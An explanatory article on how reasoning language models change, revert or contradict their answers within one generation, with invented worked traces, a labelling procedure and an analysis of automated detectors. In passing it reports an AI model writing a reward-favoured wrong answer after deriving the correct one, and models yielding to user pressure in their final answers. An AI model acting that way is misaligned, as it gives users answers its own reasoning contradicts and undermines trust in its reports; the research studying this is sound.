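# Language models that go back on an answer while generating: how it is detected and how it differs from self-contradiction

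## How a language model gives an answer and then changes it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer it, and as they do, they often name one answer, switch to another, and sometimes return to the first. An answer change is any move from one answer to a different answer to the same question within a single response. A reversion is a move back to an answer given earlier in the same response.

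A short invented example contains both. A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 15 pencils away. How many pencils remain? A model might write:

1. Seven boxes of 12 pencils make 84 pencils.
2. 84 − 15 = 69, so the answer is 69.
3. Wait, let me check the product. 7 × 10 = 70 and 2 × 2 = 4, which makes 74.
4. Then 74 − 15 = 59, so the answer is 59.
5. No, the second part should be 7 × 2 = 14, and 70 + 14 = 84.
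6. So the answer is 69.

The text goes from 69 to 59 and back, perhaps because the model made a slip and corrected it. The six lines don't show whether the model would have answered 59 if someone had stopped it after line 4. In real traces, the reasons for a change are often much less clear.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again with a slightly longer input. In symbols, the probability of a text $y_1, \dots, y_T$ after a prompt $x$ is a product with one factor per token:

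$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A language model usually picks each token partly by chance, so it can write a different text, and even reach a different answer, when it gets the same question again.

No step in this loop removes a token. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) notes that each token permanently joins the text and conditions everything after it, so the model cannot roll back an early error. In the pencil example, the "59" of line 4 is still part of the input when the model writes line 6. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) concluded that a model that has made an error sometimes cannot correct it later, because it cannot change what it has already produced. The error does stay in the text, but a later sentence can withdraw it and change the answer, and reasoning models now often write such sentences.

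Some experimental models can delete text they have already generated. *Reviser* (2026) describes models with a delete action; in 3,000 test continuations, 93–97% of the outputs contained at least one deletion, mostly local clean-up of improbable tokens. Diffusion language models, which fill in many positions in parallel, can also overwrite or blank out existing tokens, and *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tries to improve this ability in one such model. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which are used in much of the research on answer changes, can only add new tokens to the end of the text.

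Once a language model gives an answer, that answer becomes part of its input and can shape the text that follows. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, which tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions, such as whether a given number is prime. The first token was Yes or No more than 95% of the time, so the models usually answered before explaining. When the answer was wrong, the explanation often contained a false claim to support it. For instance, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. In a fresh session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%, so the errors were not simply due to a lack of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that training favours continuations consistent with the text so far. In a limited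 number of cases, GPT-4 admitted a mistake and revised its answer.

It is less clear whether a wrong answer still has an effect after the model has rejected it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models prompts that contained one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each one before solving the problem afresh. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%, and on most benchmarks an explicit warning that the solution was wrong did not restore it. The effect varied a lot. On ten hard problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, one wrong solution lowered the accuracy of the small open model GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 17.5%, but lowered GPT-5's only from 88.8% to 88.1%.

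Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found less of a problem for models that reason. They had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the earlier outputs. Models that answered directly made more new errors as the number of errors in the history rose, while models that reasoned first were largely unaffected. The results may disagree because the tasks differ, since a wrong number in a running sum gives the model less to copy than a full worked solution. Both experiments planted the errors before the response began. Cheng and colleagues suspect that a wrong answer a model writes and then drops during its own reasoning has a similar effect, but they left the question to future work.

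### The reasoning trace and the final answer

Since 2024, developers have trained models to write their reasoning before the answer. Such a model writes a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), then a marker that closes the trace, then the final answer, which is meant for the user. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used a template with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. The six pencil lines are a trace. The final answer would come after them and would presumably be 69.

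We can only presume that the final answer will agree with the reasoning trace, because nothing forces it to. The model writes the final answer token by token, with the trace as part of its input. In practice, the end of the trace influences the answer most. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports tests of this on questions that came with supporting documents. Given only the last line of the trace, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, two open models from Alibaba, scored within 2 points of their result with the whole trace. Without that line, they lost 2.9 to 8.5 points. When the experimenters replaced the correct answer inside a trace with a wrong one, the models often copied the wrong one. A trace that ends on 59 will therefore most likely lead to the answer 59, even if it contained 69 earlier.

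*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes cases in which a model under pressure from a user still reached the correct option in its reasoning trace, but then gave a wrong final answer.

### What the training rewards

Developers teach models to write useful traces largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple scoring method for mathematics, in which a program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with a stored answer, called the label. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

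Guo and colleagues trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way, with a second reward for correct formatting, and deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning itself. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Although nobody had explicitly taught the model to reconsider, its reasoning traces grew longer and came to include checks and alternative approaches. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly jumped.

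The arithmetic of the training procedure explains why a detour costs so little. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind R1-Zero, has the model write a group of attempts at the same question, 16 in this case. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, then gets an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at the pencil problem end on 69 and the other 12 don't. Leaving the formatting reward aside, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This number applies to every token in the attempt, as Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Know When to Stop*. All six pencil lines would get +1.7, including the false step "2 × 2 = 4", and a trace that stopped after line 2 would get the same. A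 trace that reached 69, carried on and finished on 59 would get −0.6 throughout, so training would penalize the correct arithmetic at its start as much as the later mistake. Training can still discourage detours indirectly, since a habit that often leads to wrong answers will appear more often in low-scoring attempts, but the reward gives no direct information about which step caused the error.

Some training does score the reasoning trace. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts outcome rewards, which depend only on the result, with process rewards, which score individual steps. Process rewards give more detailed feedback, but they come from learned models that can be biased or exploited. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) adds a reward for claims in the trace that a verifier can check. The finished DeepSeek-R1, unlike R1-Zero, was rewarded for keeping its trace in the target language, and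 its harmlessness reward also covered the trace. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI company Anthropic reported that it had mistakenly exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function while training its model Claude Mythos.

Rewarding a model for matching a label also trains it to give a wrong answer when the label is wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a geometry problem whose correct answer is 24 but for which training had rewarded 48 more highly. During training, the model repeatedly worked out 24, wrote 48, and objected to what it had written, then gave 48 as its final answer.

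### Stated and elicited answers

The 69, 59 and 69 in the pencil trace are stated answers, which the model wrote without being interrupted. To get an elicited answer, an experimenter cuts the trace off at some point, inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and makes the model answer at once. Repeating this at successive points is known as forced answer completion and gives a sequence of elicited answers. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this after every sentence and calls the resulting sequence an answer trajectory.

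The two kinds of answer can differ at the same point. Imagine two models that both wrote the six pencil lines, word for word, and an experimenter who stopped each of them after every line:

| After line | Latest stated answer | Elicited from the first model | Elicited from the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 69 | 69 |
| 2 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 3 | 69 | 59 | 69 |
| 4 | 59 | 59 | 69 |
| 5 | 59 | 69 | 69 |
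| 6 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

After line 3, the latest answer in the text is 69, but the text also contains the miscalculated 74. If the first model were made to answer at that point, it would subtract 15 from 74 and give 59. After line 5, the latest answer in the text is still 59, but the same model would give 69. The second model would give 69 at every point, even straight after writing that the answer is 59. So the detour changed what the first model would have answered, but it changed only what the second model wrote. A reader of the six lines cannot tell which model wrote them.

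The distinction also affects when an answer counts as fixed. *Concise-9B* (2026) reads out the answer every 2,048 tokens and counts it as fixed at the first readout that matches the final answer and is followed only by matching readouts. If the answer were read out after each pencil line, the first model's answer would be fixed after line 5 and the second model's after line 1.

Real models can often give their final answer when prompted before that answer appears in their written reasoning, and the size of this gap depends on the type of question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) elicited answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at points throughout their reasoning traces. They also had a second language model read each partial trace and report which answer, if any, it had reached. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, the elicited answer matched the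 final one well before the second model could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two measures improved at more similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the rates was 0.505 on the recall questions and 0.010 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the contrast was much weaker, with differences of 0.334 and 0.185. One limitation of this method is that an elicited answer shows what the model would say if stopped at that point, when it would otherwise have kept reasoning.

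Researchers have proposed four explanations for why answers change. In repair, the model finds and fixes a mistake, as appears to happen in lines 5 and 6 of the pencil trace. In fluctuation, the model briefly departs from an answer it had already settled on, then returns to it. In loss, the model reaches the correct answer, but further reasoning leads it away. In override, an answer from another source, such as memory or a user's suggestion, replaces the one the model reached by reasoning, as seems to happen with the 48 in Anthropic's geometry problem. These explanations are compatible, since they may apply to different cases. The same model may repair an error in one trace and lose a correct answer in the next.

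## How going back on an answer differs from revision and from self-contradiction

Reversion, revision and self-contradiction are defined by different criteria, though all three can look like a model changing its mind. A reversion is a return to an earlier answer, so it is identified by the order of the answers. A change of answer is a revision if the text gives a reason that bears on the answer, such as an error in an earlier step. A self-contradiction occurs when one text contains two incompatible claims and the model has withdrawn neither by the end.

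One passage can therefore earn more than one label. In the pencil example, the move from 59 back to 69 is a reversion, because 69 came first, and also a revision, because in line 5 the model identifies the mistake (the second part should be 7 × 2). The earlier move from 69 to 59 was also a revision, because the model had a reason for it, even though that reason was bad arithmetic. The trace doesn't contradict itself, since only 69 is left at the end. If the model had instead written "the answer is 69", "the answer is 59" and "the answer is 69", with nothing in between, the text would contain a reversion and a self-contradiction, but no revision.

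Much depends on what it takes to withdraw a claim. Philosophers studied this question in arguments between people long before there were language models.

### Commitment and retraction in dialogue

In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed studying arguments as moves in a dialogue with fixed rules. McMaster University's notes on the book describe its "commitment-stores", which record the commitments each speaker makes at each turn. These stores don't record beliefs. Mackenzie (2011), in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, recalls that Hamblin preferred the word "accepted" to "believed", and that inner states played no part in the formal theory.

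Prakken, in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, sets out the rules that most later systems share. If $C$ is the set of a speaker's commitments, then claiming a statement $\varphi$ adds it to the set and retracting $\varphi$ removes it:

$$\text{claim } \varphi: \; C \rightarrow C \cup \{\varphi\} \qquad\qquad \text{retract } \varphi: \; C \rightarrow C \setminus \{\varphi\}$$

The same bookkeeping works for a model's answers. If the model writes "The answer is 69", 69 goes into the store. If it then writes "No, the answer is 59", 59 replaces 69. If it instead writes "The answer is 59" with no sign that it has given up 69, both answers stay in the store, and the text contradicts itself if it ends that way. The distinction depends heavily on a small word like "no", but a reader relies on the same word to know which answer to keep.

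Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, summarises and extends *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), which he wrote with Douglas Walton. He points out that a speaker who retracts a statement is not denying having made it. The retraction changes the speaker's commitments but not the history of what the speaker said. A model that writes "69; no, 59; no, 69" ends with the same commitment store as a model that writes 69 once, so the reversion appears only in the history.

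Krabbe also separates withdrawing a claim from giving a reason for withdrawing it. In one of his examples, Peter says that the fine skating weather is holding, Olga asks why, and Peter answers, "Well, maybe not." Krabbe considers this dialogue correct because a speaker who gives up an assertion is giving in and doesn't have to argue for that. But he allows the other party to ask for a justification when someone retracts a presumption, which both sides accept until evidence turns up against it. Under the general rule, a model that writes "No, 59" has made a valid retraction, which is neither a revision nor a self-contradiction, though it may be poor mathematics.

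In one of Hamblin's systems, a speaker can be committed to both a statement and its negation until the other party says "Resolve", and must then drop one. A reasoning trace has no other party, so both claims stay if the model doesn't detect the conflict.

Retracting one claim can also mean retracting others. Under Walton and Krabbe's rules, if an argument needs several premises together and the speaker withdraws one, the others are withdrawn too, along with any reasons given for that premise. The conclusion stands, because the speaker may still find another argument for it. The rule about conclusions doesn't fit calculations well. In line 5 of the pencil trace, the model rejects the step that produced 74. The answer 59 had no other support, and the model goes on to give a different answer, so it makes sense to treat 59 as withdrawn even though the model never writes that 59 is wrong.

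When checking a model's output for self-contradiction, it is better to compare only the claims that the text states. Walton and Krabbe's system also considers what those claims imply. As Prakken explains, a retraction succeeds in that system only if the speaker's remaining commitments no longer imply the retracted claim. That rule suits debate, where a speaker who keeps all the premises can't disown what follows from them. But the premises of a mathematics problem imply its correct answer, so any model that restated the problem and then got it wrong would be contradicting itself, and "self-contradiction" would mean little more than "wrong".

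Commitments also explain why the three labels apply differently to stated and elicited answers. Prakken notes that a speaker's public commitments need not match the speaker's beliefs. Similarly, the second imagined pencil model committed to 59 in line 4, although its elicited answer was 69 throughout. A sequence of elicited answers can contain a reversion because it has an order, but it can't contain a self-contradiction, because each answer comes from a separate continuation and none is part of the trace. Only the text can show whether a change was a revision.

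### Self-repair in speech

People also correct themselves in the middle of speaking. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed 959 spontaneous repairs by 53 Dutch-speaking adults, who were describing patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. One speaker said (in translation), "Go from left again to, uh..., from pink again to blue." Levelt calls the faulty part, "left", the reparandum. An editing phase follows, here with the editing term "uh", and then the repair itself, "from pink again to blue".

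Answer changes often have the same form. A model writes "the answer is 59", then "no" or "wait", then "the answer is 69". It would be easy to conclude that the editing term is the sign of a change, but Levelt's counts suggest otherwise:

| What the speaker did | Repairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed an error, usually a wrong word | 399 | 42% |
| Replaced correct wording with clearer or more suitable wording | 290 | 30% |
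| Hesitated or repeated words, with no change in content | 236 | 25% |
| Switched to a different message | 10 | 1% |
| Other, too confused to classify | 24 | 2.5% |

In a quarter of the cases, the speaker interrupted the sentence but changed nothing. A model does something similar when it writes "Wait, let me check", does the sum again and confirms 69. Such a passage contains no answer change, however hesitant it sounds. In the 290 changes of wording, the speaker did replace something. One speaker said "a blue spot, a blue disc", where the second phrase is more precise but does not correct an error.

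Levelt also counted repairs whether or not they were right. Some repairs needed repairing themselves, and in 159 cases one utterance contained two or more repairs. The same thing happens in the pencil trace, where line 3 changes a product that was already right and line 5 corrects that change. It makes sense to count revisions the same way. If a revision had to be correct, nobody could label a passage without first solving the problem, and revisions would improve answers by definition.

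Levelt and Cutler (1983), in *Prosodic marking in speech repair*, say that speakers who correct themselves have to make clear to the listener that the original utterance was faulty, where the fault was and how to correct it. "No, the second part should be 7 × 2 = 14" does all three. A reader who sees only "No, 59" knows to replace the earlier answer with 59, but not where the fault was.

Corrections in a reasoning trace share their form with corrections in speech, but they may have a different cause. Levelt favoured a theory in which speakers listen to their own speech, including inner speech, and compare it with the message they intended. The text of a reasoning trace doesn't show whether the model had anything like an intended answer to compare with.

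### How research on language models defines self-contradiction

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, reported self-contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences that ChatGPT produced. Their abstract speaks of two contradictory sentences "within the same context", which sounds as if both sentences appeared in one text. They didn't. The procedure worked as follows:

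1. A model wrote an encyclopedia-style description of a person or thing.
2. A program took a sentence from the description and extracted a fact from it, such as a date of birth.
3. The experimenters gave the model the text that came before the sentence, left the fact blank, and asked for a new sentence to fill the gap.
4. A language model judged whether the new sentence contradicted the original one. For the main results, human annotators also labelled the pairs.

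One description was of the computer scientist William T. Freeman. It gave his date of birth as August 15, 1955, and the new sentence gave 1960. (He was born in 1957.) A reader of the description would have seen only the first date. In formal terms, Mündler and colleagues define a self-contradiction as a pair of logically inconsistent sentences $x$ and $x'$, each drawn from the same model given the same context $c$:

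$$x \sim \mathrm{LM}(\cdot \mid c), \qquad x' \sim \mathrm{LM}(\cdot \mid c)$$

In practice, the two matched less closely than the formula suggests. The second sentence came from a different prompt, and for ChatGPT and GPT-4 the experimenters also generated it without the randomness they had used for the description.

The 17.7% is the share of sentences for which the experimenters got the model to produce at least one contradictory alternative. It ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. The figure doesn't include contradictions between different parts of the same text, which Mündler and colleagues left to future work.

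These two quantities can differ widely. Suppose a model answers 69 in 80% of fresh attempts at the pencil problem and 59 in the other 20%. Two attempts will disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, yet each attempt may be internally consistent. The snowballing that Zhang and colleagues observed makes such a gap plausible, since it depends on the earlier claim being in the model's context. In the procedure of Mündler and colleagues, the model writes its second sentence without the first in context. Conversely, a model may give the same answer every time it is sampled at one point in the text, but a different answer later on.

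The method is still useful for its intended purpose of finding invented facts. If two sentences contradict each other, at least one must be false, and in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs both were. But it measures how much a model varies between samples, so it provides little evidence of how often a model goes back on an answer or gives two answers without withdrawing either.

A more recent definition does concern a single text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a test of 2,415 questions about images and looked for several faults in the responses, including logical contradiction. For a contradiction, a judge must find two specific passages that meet all of these conditions:

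- They are about the same object, quantity or conclusion.
- They assume the same conditions, time and way of measuring.
- They cannot both be true.
- The model has not withdrawn either one or presented it as a mere alternative.
- Both remain active claims in the answer.

In one example of self-contradiction, a response identifies a person as item 4 in a list and then concludes that the person is the fifth. A response also contradicts itself if it derives one result and then gives another as its final answer without abandoning the first. Corrected statements, hedged guesses and plain mistakes don't count as self-contradiction.

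Wang and colleagues, however, judged only the final response and excluded any separate reasoning trace. A model could therefore change its answer repeatedly in the trace without being marked as contradicting itself, provided that the response was consistent. The judge would also miss a mismatch between the two, such as a trace that ended on 69 followed by a response that gave only 59. When a model wavered in the response itself, the judge recorded this as a separate fault, leaked reasoning.

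*AbductionBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to the trace. It has a judge mark a step if a later step contradicts it and the model never goes back to "acknowledge or resolve" the conflict. A self-correction counts as backtracking instead. The word "acknowledge" makes this definition more lenient. A model might write, "I got 69 before and 59 now, which is odd", and stop there. Under these instructions, the passage is not an unresolved contradiction, but it makes more sense to call it one because the model has not withdrawn either answer.

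*SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on handling errors in AI agents, defines self-contradiction more broadly, including any response that contradicts the model's earlier statements "without any new information being introduced", whether in one turn or across several. Taken literally, this would count "The answer is 69. No, 59" as a contradiction, although the model has withdrawn the 69. The definition mixes up the reasons for a change with the claims that remain after it. The narrower definition of Wang and colleagues works better for answer changes, as long as one applies it to the trace and the final answer together.

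Contradictions are hard for judges to label, even with a careful definition. Wang and colleagues compared five language models with human annotators on 2,500 responses, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged. The models scored between 56.1% and 62.5% on contradiction, compared with more than 90% on leaked reasoning, which has obvious surface signs.

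### A decision procedure

The following steps separate the three notions. They apply to one generation, which includes both the reasoning trace and the final answer.

1. Fix the question, and list in order the answers that the model commits itself to: $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$. Treat equivalent forms as one answer, leave out guesses that the model is only trying out, and skip immediate repeats.
2. Check the order. Every move from $a_{k-1}$ to $a_k$ is an answer change. It is a reversion if $a_k = a_j$ for some earlier $j < k-1$.
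3. Check the grounds. If the text gives a reason for the change that bears on the answer, the change is a revision. The reason doesn't have to be correct.
4. Check what is left standing. Cross out each answer that the model has withdrawn, unless the model gave it again afterwards. If two incompatible answers remain, the text contradicts itself.

A model withdraws an answer when it rejects that answer ("no", "that's wrong"), explicitly chooses another over it, or rejects the step that led to it and gives a different answer. Labeling a different answer "final answer" does not by itself withdraw the earlier one. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a response first identifies an ancient Chinese vessel as a bronze *zun* and ends with "Final answer: bronze *ding*". They count this as a contradiction.

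Here is the procedure applied to six invented passages. The question is when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. The correct answer is 11:05.

| Case | Passage | Reversion? | Revision? | Self-contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified correction | 85 minutes is 1 hour 15, so it arrives at 10:55. No, 85 minutes is 1 hour 25, so it arrives at 11:05. | no | yes | no |
| Unexplained switch | It arrives at 11:05. No, it arrives at 10:55. | no | no | no |
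| Justified return | 85 minutes is 1 hour 25, so it arrives at 11:05. Wait, 85 − 60 is 15, so it arrives at 10:55 instead. No, 85 − 60 is 25, so it arrives at 11:05. | yes | yes | no |
| Unexplained return | It arrives at 11:05. No, 10:55. No, 11:05. | yes | no | no |
| Two answers left standing | It arrives at 11:05. Since it arrives at 10:55, a passenger can catch the 11:00 bus. | no | no | yes |
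| Final answer conflicts with derivation | 85 minutes is 1 hour 25, and 9:40 plus 1 hour 25 is 11:05. Final answer: 10:55. | no | no | yes |

The unexplained switch is perhaps the most surprising row, because it gets "no" in every column. The model changes its answer, here from a correct one to a wrong one, but it does not go back to anything, gives no reason and leaves only one answer in place. Unlike in the bus passage, the user can tell which answer the model ended up giving, so this passage is not a contradiction, though people might call it one.

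The last two rows get the same labels but differ in one practical respect. When the final answer conflicts with the derivation, a grading program will mark 10:55 wrong and ignore the 11:05. The location of the conflicting claims is worth recording because a final answer that departs from a sound derivation is one of the things the override explanation is meant to account for.

A reversion can also end in a self-contradiction. If the bus passage continued with "So the answer is 11:05", the model would have returned to its first answer without withdrawing the second. Similarly, in Anthropic's geometry problem, an example of what the company calls answer thrashing, the model's final answer contradicted its own working.

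The third step needs the most judgement. Neither "Wait, let me double-check" nor "this seems too easy" gives a reason for a new answer, because the first only announces a check and the second is about the problem as a whole. A fresh calculation that leads to the new answer does give a reason, so the change is a revision even if the model never finds the mistake in the old answer. The label describes only what is in the text. The reason a model gives may have had little to do with why its answer changed, and reading the text alone can't show whether it did.

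### Borderline cases

If a model writes 1/2 and later 0.5, its answer hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues likewise don't count equivalent restatements or unit conversions as contradictions, and the speaker who went from "a blue spot" to "a blue disc" made a similar restatement. Whether 1/3 and 0.33 are the same answer depends on the precision required. If a question requires a particular form, such as a fraction, a grading program may accept 1/2 and reject 0.5, but this difference in score doesn't mean the answer has changed.

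Models also try out answers without committing to them. If a model writes "Suppose it arrives at 10:55. Then the journey took 75 minutes, which is too short", it has no answer to withdraw. A useful test is whether the sentence would have answered the question if the text had ended there, as "It arrives at 10:55" would and "let me try 10:55" would not. Hedged answers fall in between. Wang and colleagues don't count "possibly" or "probably" as definite claims, which is reasonable for contradictions, because two possibilities can both be open. When listing a model's answers in order, however, it seems too strict to ignore "it's probably 10:55" if the model then treats 10:55 as its answer. A sensible compromise is to list a hedged answer if the model later relies on it or ends on it.

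A model may also change its interpretation of the question. Suppose the train crosses into a time zone one hour behind. The model first answers 11:05, then interprets the question as being about local time and answers 10:05. Although the two times answer different readings of the question, this is better called an answer change, because the user asked only one question and would now get a different answer to it. It is also a revision, because the new reading is a reason for the change. It is not a self-contradiction, since each time is correct under its own reading. If the model gives both times from the start and labels each with its time zone, the answer does not change. If it switches from one to the other without explanation, a reader finds two seemingly incompatible arrival times and cannot tell that they refer to different time zones.

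Different answers in separate samples don't fall under any of the three terms. If a model answers 11:05 in one session and 10:55 in another, no single text contains both, and neither answer is a return to the other or a correction of it. The model is inconsistent in the ordinary sense, and Mündler and colleagues measured roughly this kind of inconsistency. Counting such cases as answer changes would be a mistake, because it would make a model that guesses differently each time look like one that keeps changing its answer within a response.

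The last case is a model that gives way to a user. The model answers 11:05, the user writes "Are you sure? I think it's 10:55", and the model replies that the user is right. For Krabbe, this is a standard retraction, much like Peter giving up his claim about the skating weather. But the two answers belong to different generations, with the user's message between them, so this is not an answer change in the sense defined here and needs separate study. If the user's suggestion is already in the prompt, a model may work out 11:05 in its reasoning trace and then give the user's 10:55 as its final answer. Both answers are then in one generation, so the usual procedure applies, and the response contradicts itself if the model never withdrew the 11:05.

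## Detecting answer changes in the written text

A single experiment may produce a million traces, too many to check by hand, so researchers use programs that search for stated answers, phrases such as "wait", or conflicting claims. These programs often give different results for the same trace because only a list of stated answers shows answer changes directly.

### Extracting the stated answers

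The most direct method automates the first half of the decision procedure from the previous section. It takes four steps:

1. Split the response into the reasoning trace and the final answer, using the marker that closes the trace.
2. Search the trace for phrases that give an answer, and save each answer with its position.
3. Rewrite equivalent answers in the same form.
4. Arrange the answers by position, add the final answer at the end, and flag changes and reversions.

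Lee and colleagues search for boxed answers, "the answer is X" and looser phrasings. A boxed answer, such as `\boxed{69}`, uses a typesetting command that draws a box around the result. In the pencil trace, the pattern "the answer is X" matches 69, 59 and 69, so the program correctly flags two changes and one reversion.

Looser patterns catch more answers but also more numbers that aren't answers. If the program also accepts any number after "make" or "makes", it picks up the 84 in line 1 and the 74 in line 3, which are totals before the school gives any pencils away. The list becomes 84, 69, 74, 59, 69, with four changes instead of two. A program with only strict patterns would miss an answer like "that leaves 59".

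The third step is easy to underrate. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a program that removed typesetting commands, spaces and trivial differences in format before marking answers to mathematics problems. Extracted answers need similar cleaning, or a model that writes 11:05 and then 11.05 will seem to have changed its answer. But too much cleaning hides real changes. For example, if the program rounds to one decimal place, it will miss a change from 0.33 to 0.28 because both become 0.3.

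The method also depends on the model stating its answers while it reasons. For mathematics problems, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted the model to put the final answer only in the section after the trace. A model that follows this instruction may never write "the answer is 69" in the trace, and an extractor would then find no changes, however often the model's answer changed.

### Requiring a cue and a change of plan

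The detector that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro built doesn't need stated answers. It looks for what they call a reasoning shift, which requires both a phrase of reconsideration and a material change in the reasoning. It works as follows:

1. A program extracts the trace and cuts it to 4,096 characters.
2. The program searches the trace for cues from a long list, which includes "wait", "scratch that", "I misread" and "dead end". If it finds none, it records no shift.
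3. If there is a cue, the language model GPT-4o acts as a judge. It decides whether the trace also rejects or corrects an earlier idea, picks a new candidate answer, switches method or resolves a contradiction.
4. The program records the verdict. An uncertain or invalid verdict counts as no shift.

Words like "but" and "maybe" don't count as cues, and a change of notation doesn't count as a material change. In one comparison on a small Qwen model, adding the judge reduced the share of mathematics traces flagged from 1.2% with cues alone to 0.3%. The exact rates are doubtful, because the paper's main results give 2.2% for the same model, task and temperature (which controls how random the sampling is).

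A detector that requires a cue will miss any shift without one. Human annotators read 100 responses that contained no cues and found no shifts, but a sample this small can't rule out a low rate. If 3% of such responses contained a shift, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). The detector flagged only 2.65% of this model's mathematics traces, so it could be missing about as many shifts as it finds.

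Agreement figures need similar care when shifts are rare. Five versions of the judge's instructions gave the same label to more than 98% of traces, but judges who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which was about 95%. Kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge reached a kappa of 0.79 against the majority vote of human annotators on 20 traces. Pairs of humans agreed much less, with an average kappa of 0.42.

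The humans also had a narrower task than the judge. Their instructions were to answer "yes" only for a real switch of method and to ignore small arithmetic fixes. The move from 59 back to 69 in the pencil trace is an arithmetic fix, so the humans should ignore it, while the judge could accept it as a correction. In one of the worked examples for annotators, a model starts solving $x^2 - 5x - 14 = 0$ by completing the square, then switches to factoring because the first method is awkward. This counts as a shift, even though the model may not have given up any answer. The human check is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector finds answer changes.

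The 4,096-character limit may also cause misses. The judge's prompt labels the trace "truncated if long", which suggests that the program keeps the beginning and drops the end, though the wording is ambiguous. If the program keeps the beginning, it will miss late changes, including any that produce the final answer. The cue search runs after the cut, so a late "wait" would never reach the judge. If the program keeps the end, it will lose early answers, and a return to one of them will look like a move to a new answer.

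The 4,096-character limit probably mattered little for the mathematics traces in the main experiments, because the prompt capped each response at 750 tokens, or about 3,000 characters at roughly four characters per token. It would matter a great deal for models that reason at length, since they would reach the limit after only about 1,000 tokens.

Some of the cues in the crossword traces may also have been copied from the prompt, which included an instruction to start again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a solution failed a check.

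### Both detectors on one trace

An invented trace shows how the two methods fail differently. The question is again when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes.

1. 85 minutes is 1 hour 25, so the answer is 11:05.
2. Wait, let me check. 9:40 plus 1 hour is 10:40, and another 25 minutes makes 11:05.
3. Suppose the answer is 11:15. The journey would take 95 minutes, which is too long.
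4. Counting on from 9:40, the answer is 10:55.

The final answer is 10:55. The trace contains one answer change, from 11:05 to 10:55, and the model gives no sign of making it. An extractor that searches for "the answer is X" lists 11:05, 11:15 and 10:55:

| Line | What happens | Answer extractor | Cue plus judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Wait" leads only to a confirmation | correctly ignores it | correctly ignores it |
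| 3 | The model tries out an answer and rejects it | false alarm | correctly ignores it |
| 4 | The model switches answers silently | hit | miss |
| Total | | 1 hit, 0 misses, 1 false alarm | 0 hits, 1 miss, 0 false alarms |

The right-hand column shows the results if the judge follows its instructions. The trace passes the cue search because it contains "wait", and a careless judge might connect that word with the 10:55 two lines later and report a shift. To guard against this, the judge has to quote an excerpt of at most 140 characters, starting at the first cue. Here the excerpt ends before line 4. A detector that used cue words alone would do worst, since it would flag the harmless "wait" and miss the silent switch.

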